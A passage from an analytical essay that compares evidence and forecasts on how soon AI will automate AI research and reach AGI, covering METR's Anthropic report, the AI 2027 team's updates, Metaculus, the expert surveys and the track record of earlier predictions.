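Benjamin Todd extends this trend in a calculation that Zvi quotes, which has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly automating it fully by the end of that year. But the index measures a share of the work, and the last part may be both the hardest to automate and the most important. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, a company could hand over 26 percent of its work and gain little speed if the people doing the rest still decided when each project could move forward.

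The index is consistent with METR's finding if the quarter of the work that Claude leads consists mainly of well-defined tasks, as the finding suggests. Claude can lead such tasks without making any highly significant contribution of its own to the most important stages of training.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The standard does not require the judgement that sceptics think AI lacks, so meeting it does not answer their objection. OpenAI's own measurements also show that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher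 by March 2028, which would have to do much more than follow instructions well.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the missing judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tackled the questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the answers were not online or in the agents' training data.

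The original researchers rejected both of the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the weakness was not limited to Claude.

Scientists may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, and the models tested were weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. Still, this is the only one of these tests in which independent experts judged complete attempts at open-ended research. It supports what METR heard in its interviews, which was that AI was carrying out researchers' ideas much faster but people still supplied most of the good ideas. METR's assessment includes no comparable test of the three unreleased models, so it is not publicly known whether they choose hypotheses any better.

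## The forecasts each side relies on

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how soon AI will learn to choose good research questions, but several groups publish forecasts of when it will gain that ability or broader ones. The predicted dates run from 2027 to the end of the century. People who expect a fast takeoff cite the early dates and sceptics cite the late ones, often without mentioning that the forecasts are for different events.

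### Who forecasts, and how

The small team behind *AI 2027* gives the earliest dates and revises its forecasts every few months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

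To predict when this milestone will be reached, the team first used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on how much faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that the part of the speed-up above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the part above 1 is 0.5. Four doublings would bring it to 8, so engineers would work nine times as fast. At six months per doubling, that would take two years. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are uncertain because engineers judge their own speed badly.

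METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most bullish version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

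They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog put Kokotajlo's figure for this at 23 percent in August.

The team estimated its new dates in several ways. If AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, kept improving at the recent rate, it would reach the required level in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation index gave a date of late 2027, and doing the same with employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The team also reran its full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

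Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecast dates are too early. A model that assigned such a low probability to the present may also be wrong about the future. The team looked for the error in its model but reached no firm conclusion. thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

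The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gets much later dates from LEAP, its standing panel on AI. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. So the experts in effect gave AGI only about a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) by 2050.

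Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines them. In late July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast when "weakly general AI" would arrive, with a median of August 2028. About 1,900 had forecast when the first "general AI system" would arrive, with a median of October 2032. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

Academic researchers give later dates than Metaculus. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 of them in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. For that round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, the organisation emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading outlets. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had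 invited by mistake. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, whereas in 2016 it had been 2061.

Almost none of the models in the present dispute existed when the researchers answered the survey. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. This shortage could matter a great deal, because *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff, but only 39 percent of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff have seen unreleased models, but they also own shares, which gives them a financial interest in the company's success.

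The laboratories set dates too. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028, and Anthropic told the United States government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do all or virtually all AI research, and most of the scientific work that people can do remotely. A company can work towards its own target and decide when to announce that it has succeeded, so a target is a different kind of evidence from an outsider's forecast.

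| Made | Forecaster | Method | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | A small team's judgement, informed by models | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | The same | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Combined forecasts of volunteers | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
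| July 2026 | Metaculus | The same | First "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Survey of a standing panel | AI better than leading professionals in every non-physical job | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | Survey of published researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
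| December 2024 | AI Impacts | The same | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Repeated in 2026 | OpenAI | Company target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Company prediction | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

### How much the definitions explain

An automated coder only has to replace people in one occupation, at the companies that are best at using AI. It doesn't have to match human engineers at every task, because the company is only choosing between having AI and having people.

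To count as weakly general AI on Metaculus, a single system has to pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn to play a video game from 1984. The later date is for a system that can also assemble a model car. A system that passed every test might still be a mediocre engineer, and an excellent automated coder might fail at the video game.

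The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI far more strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI surpassed the best people in 199 of 200 such occupations, it would still not count as AGI. The arrival date therefore depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to reach that level, which could be one with little data and slow feedback. A forecaster can expect an automated coder and weakly general AI in 2028 and this kind of AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

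The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the event itself. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than a person, but 2098 for machines able to take over every occupation. That gap of 56 years is down from 69 in the 2023 survey, yet a machine that meets the first target should also meet the second. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same event in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The exact year 2042 therefore deserves little weight. The move from 2061 to 2042 is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same.

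But the definitions do not fully explain the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues forecast a white-collar AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts gave AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The two groups disagree by more than 20 years about nearly the same event. The experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which may explain part of the gap but hardly most of it.

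### What the 76 percent were asked

Against the laboratories, AI Now cites a 2025 survey in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the respondents, most of whom were academics, 76 percent called it unlikely or very unlikely.

The question contains no date. A researcher who thought AGI needed one new idea, and expected someone to have it in 2026, would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who expected no AGI this century. The question also doesn't specify how much a method can change before it stops being a current approach. Laboratories had only just begun to train models on long chains of reasoning, which some respondents may have counted as scaling and others as something new.

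A smaller poll shows that some researchers hold both beliefs. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on 103 AI researchers whom Cybernews questioned online in October 2026. About 52 percent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. But 22 percent said it already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years, 66 percent in all. Since 52 and 66 add up to 118, at least 18 percent must have given both answers, so a researcher can doubt present methods and still expect AGI soon. The sample is too small to show what the profession as a whole believes.

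The 2025 survey also does not cover takeoff speed. Progress after a breakthrough could be slow, or it could be very fast because companies would already have the chips to run millions of copies of the new system.

### Forecasts of speed

Most forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone but not what happens afterward. The two dates from Lifland and colleagues do imply a speed. In many of the futures they consider likely, AI goes from replacing AI researchers to replacing all white-collar workers within months. Christiano and Erdil have also given probabilities for a rapid takeoff. These are the opinions of a handful of people who study the subject, and there is no large survey of such opinions.

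In a more systematic pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger computers and better algorithms in one number. If a new model uses twice the computation of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold speed-up meant that effective compute would rise by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

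The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought a sudden rise in physical computing power was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training.

METR then asked what they would think if, by 2027, AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to only 20.5 percent, so this result would remove most of the disagreement. Oddly, the experts hardly moved, though with only eight of them the median could be misleading. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would not have changed either group's forecasts much, because many of them already expected it.

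The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent this.

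METR warns that the sample was small and that some participants may have misunderstood the definitions. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The question may also be out of date, since its baseline ends before progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was about twice its pace since March 2024, so it could already be three times the average for 2018 to 2024 if benchmark scores are a fair guide to effective compute. However, the faster pace would count only if it began by the start of 2027 and lasted two full years.

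### How earlier predictions turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until it arrives or the date passes, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But many predictions about smaller steps have now come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with events, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. He was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, and he was still too cautious about the benchmarks:

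| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
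| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd blames his own errors mainly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread percentages. When progress on a test is exponential, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but it looks like going from 10 to 12.

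If most forecasters made the same mistake about whether a trend would last, the table's five rows are closer to one mistake than to five separate ones. That makes them weaker evidence that experts always underestimate AI.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has used Claude to shorten its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If either result holds up, the median was wrong by about 28 years. Eric Schmidt was among the few who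 predicted this kind of progress, which he did in July 2025. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. That supports the view that society absorbs AI slowly, at least over 18 months.

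### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has graded its own scenario more than once. According to Second Thoughts, a newsletter, an early grading found that events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. AI's speed-up of research, which matters most for a takeoff, was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Revenue was 80 percent of the prediction.

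The scenario's grades have since improved. Todd reports that by August the team thought events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

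If that last figure is right, the scenario's least accurate prediction has become one of its most accurate in less than a year. But the figure depends entirely on METR's estimate, and at the low end of METR's range, 1.3-fold, AI's effect on research would still fall well short of the scenario. AI has also fallen further behind the scenario since June on real research tasks at OpenAI, according to Naam's figures, though he grants that some of these forecasters' predictions have been "stunningly accurate".

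Even at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's superintelligence would still arrive quite soon, in about the middle of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. That date is probably too early, because the last part of the scenario depends on the research speed-up, where the early grading found the largest shortfall.

The title has also misled people about what the authors predicted. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance, 2029 a 12 percent chance and 2030 a 10 percent chance. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 percent. The absence of AGI in 2027 would not by itself prove this forecaster wrong.

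### What the laboratories' leaders got right and wrong

Leaders of the laboratories have mostly erred in the other direction, by predicting progress too early. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after that period ended, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged, and Anthropic has strong reasons to use its own model. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person within one or two years. By most definitions, no such system existed when the two years ended, although Musk now says that superintelligence has arrived.

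Other predictions came true on time. In June 2025, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that can work out new insights, and this year's results in mathematics fit most readings of that prediction. OpenAI had set September 2026 as the target date for its automated research intern and announced the intern that month, though the company itself defined the term and judged whether its system qualified.

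Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI has only a few months left to come true. At the end of November, Amodei still thought models could not build their successors unaided. On Redwood's reading of "powerful AI", the prediction will fail unless they gain that ability very soon.

Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule fairly well, since it had nearly come true after 14 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and critics then accused him of believing the companies' hype. But most of his comparisons use published numbers, and he reports his own misses.

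Even people who expected very fast progress have sometimes underestimated it. The AI Futures Project's model had almost ruled out the acceleration that METR reported. Zvi argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been describing their progress openly. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

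Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. No comparable record exists for research judgement or most office work, so their caution there may yet prove correct.

Todd's rule would put the arrival of OpenAI's automated researcher, which was expected in 16 months as of November 2026, between March 2028 and November 2030. The rule is based on predictions over much shorter periods, and it may not hold for a system that needs judgement as well as skill. Correcting the expert panel's date of 2050 is harder still. Todd had expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close more than three years early, but we can't infer from that whether AI will surpass the best lawyers and managers three years early, 20 years early or late.
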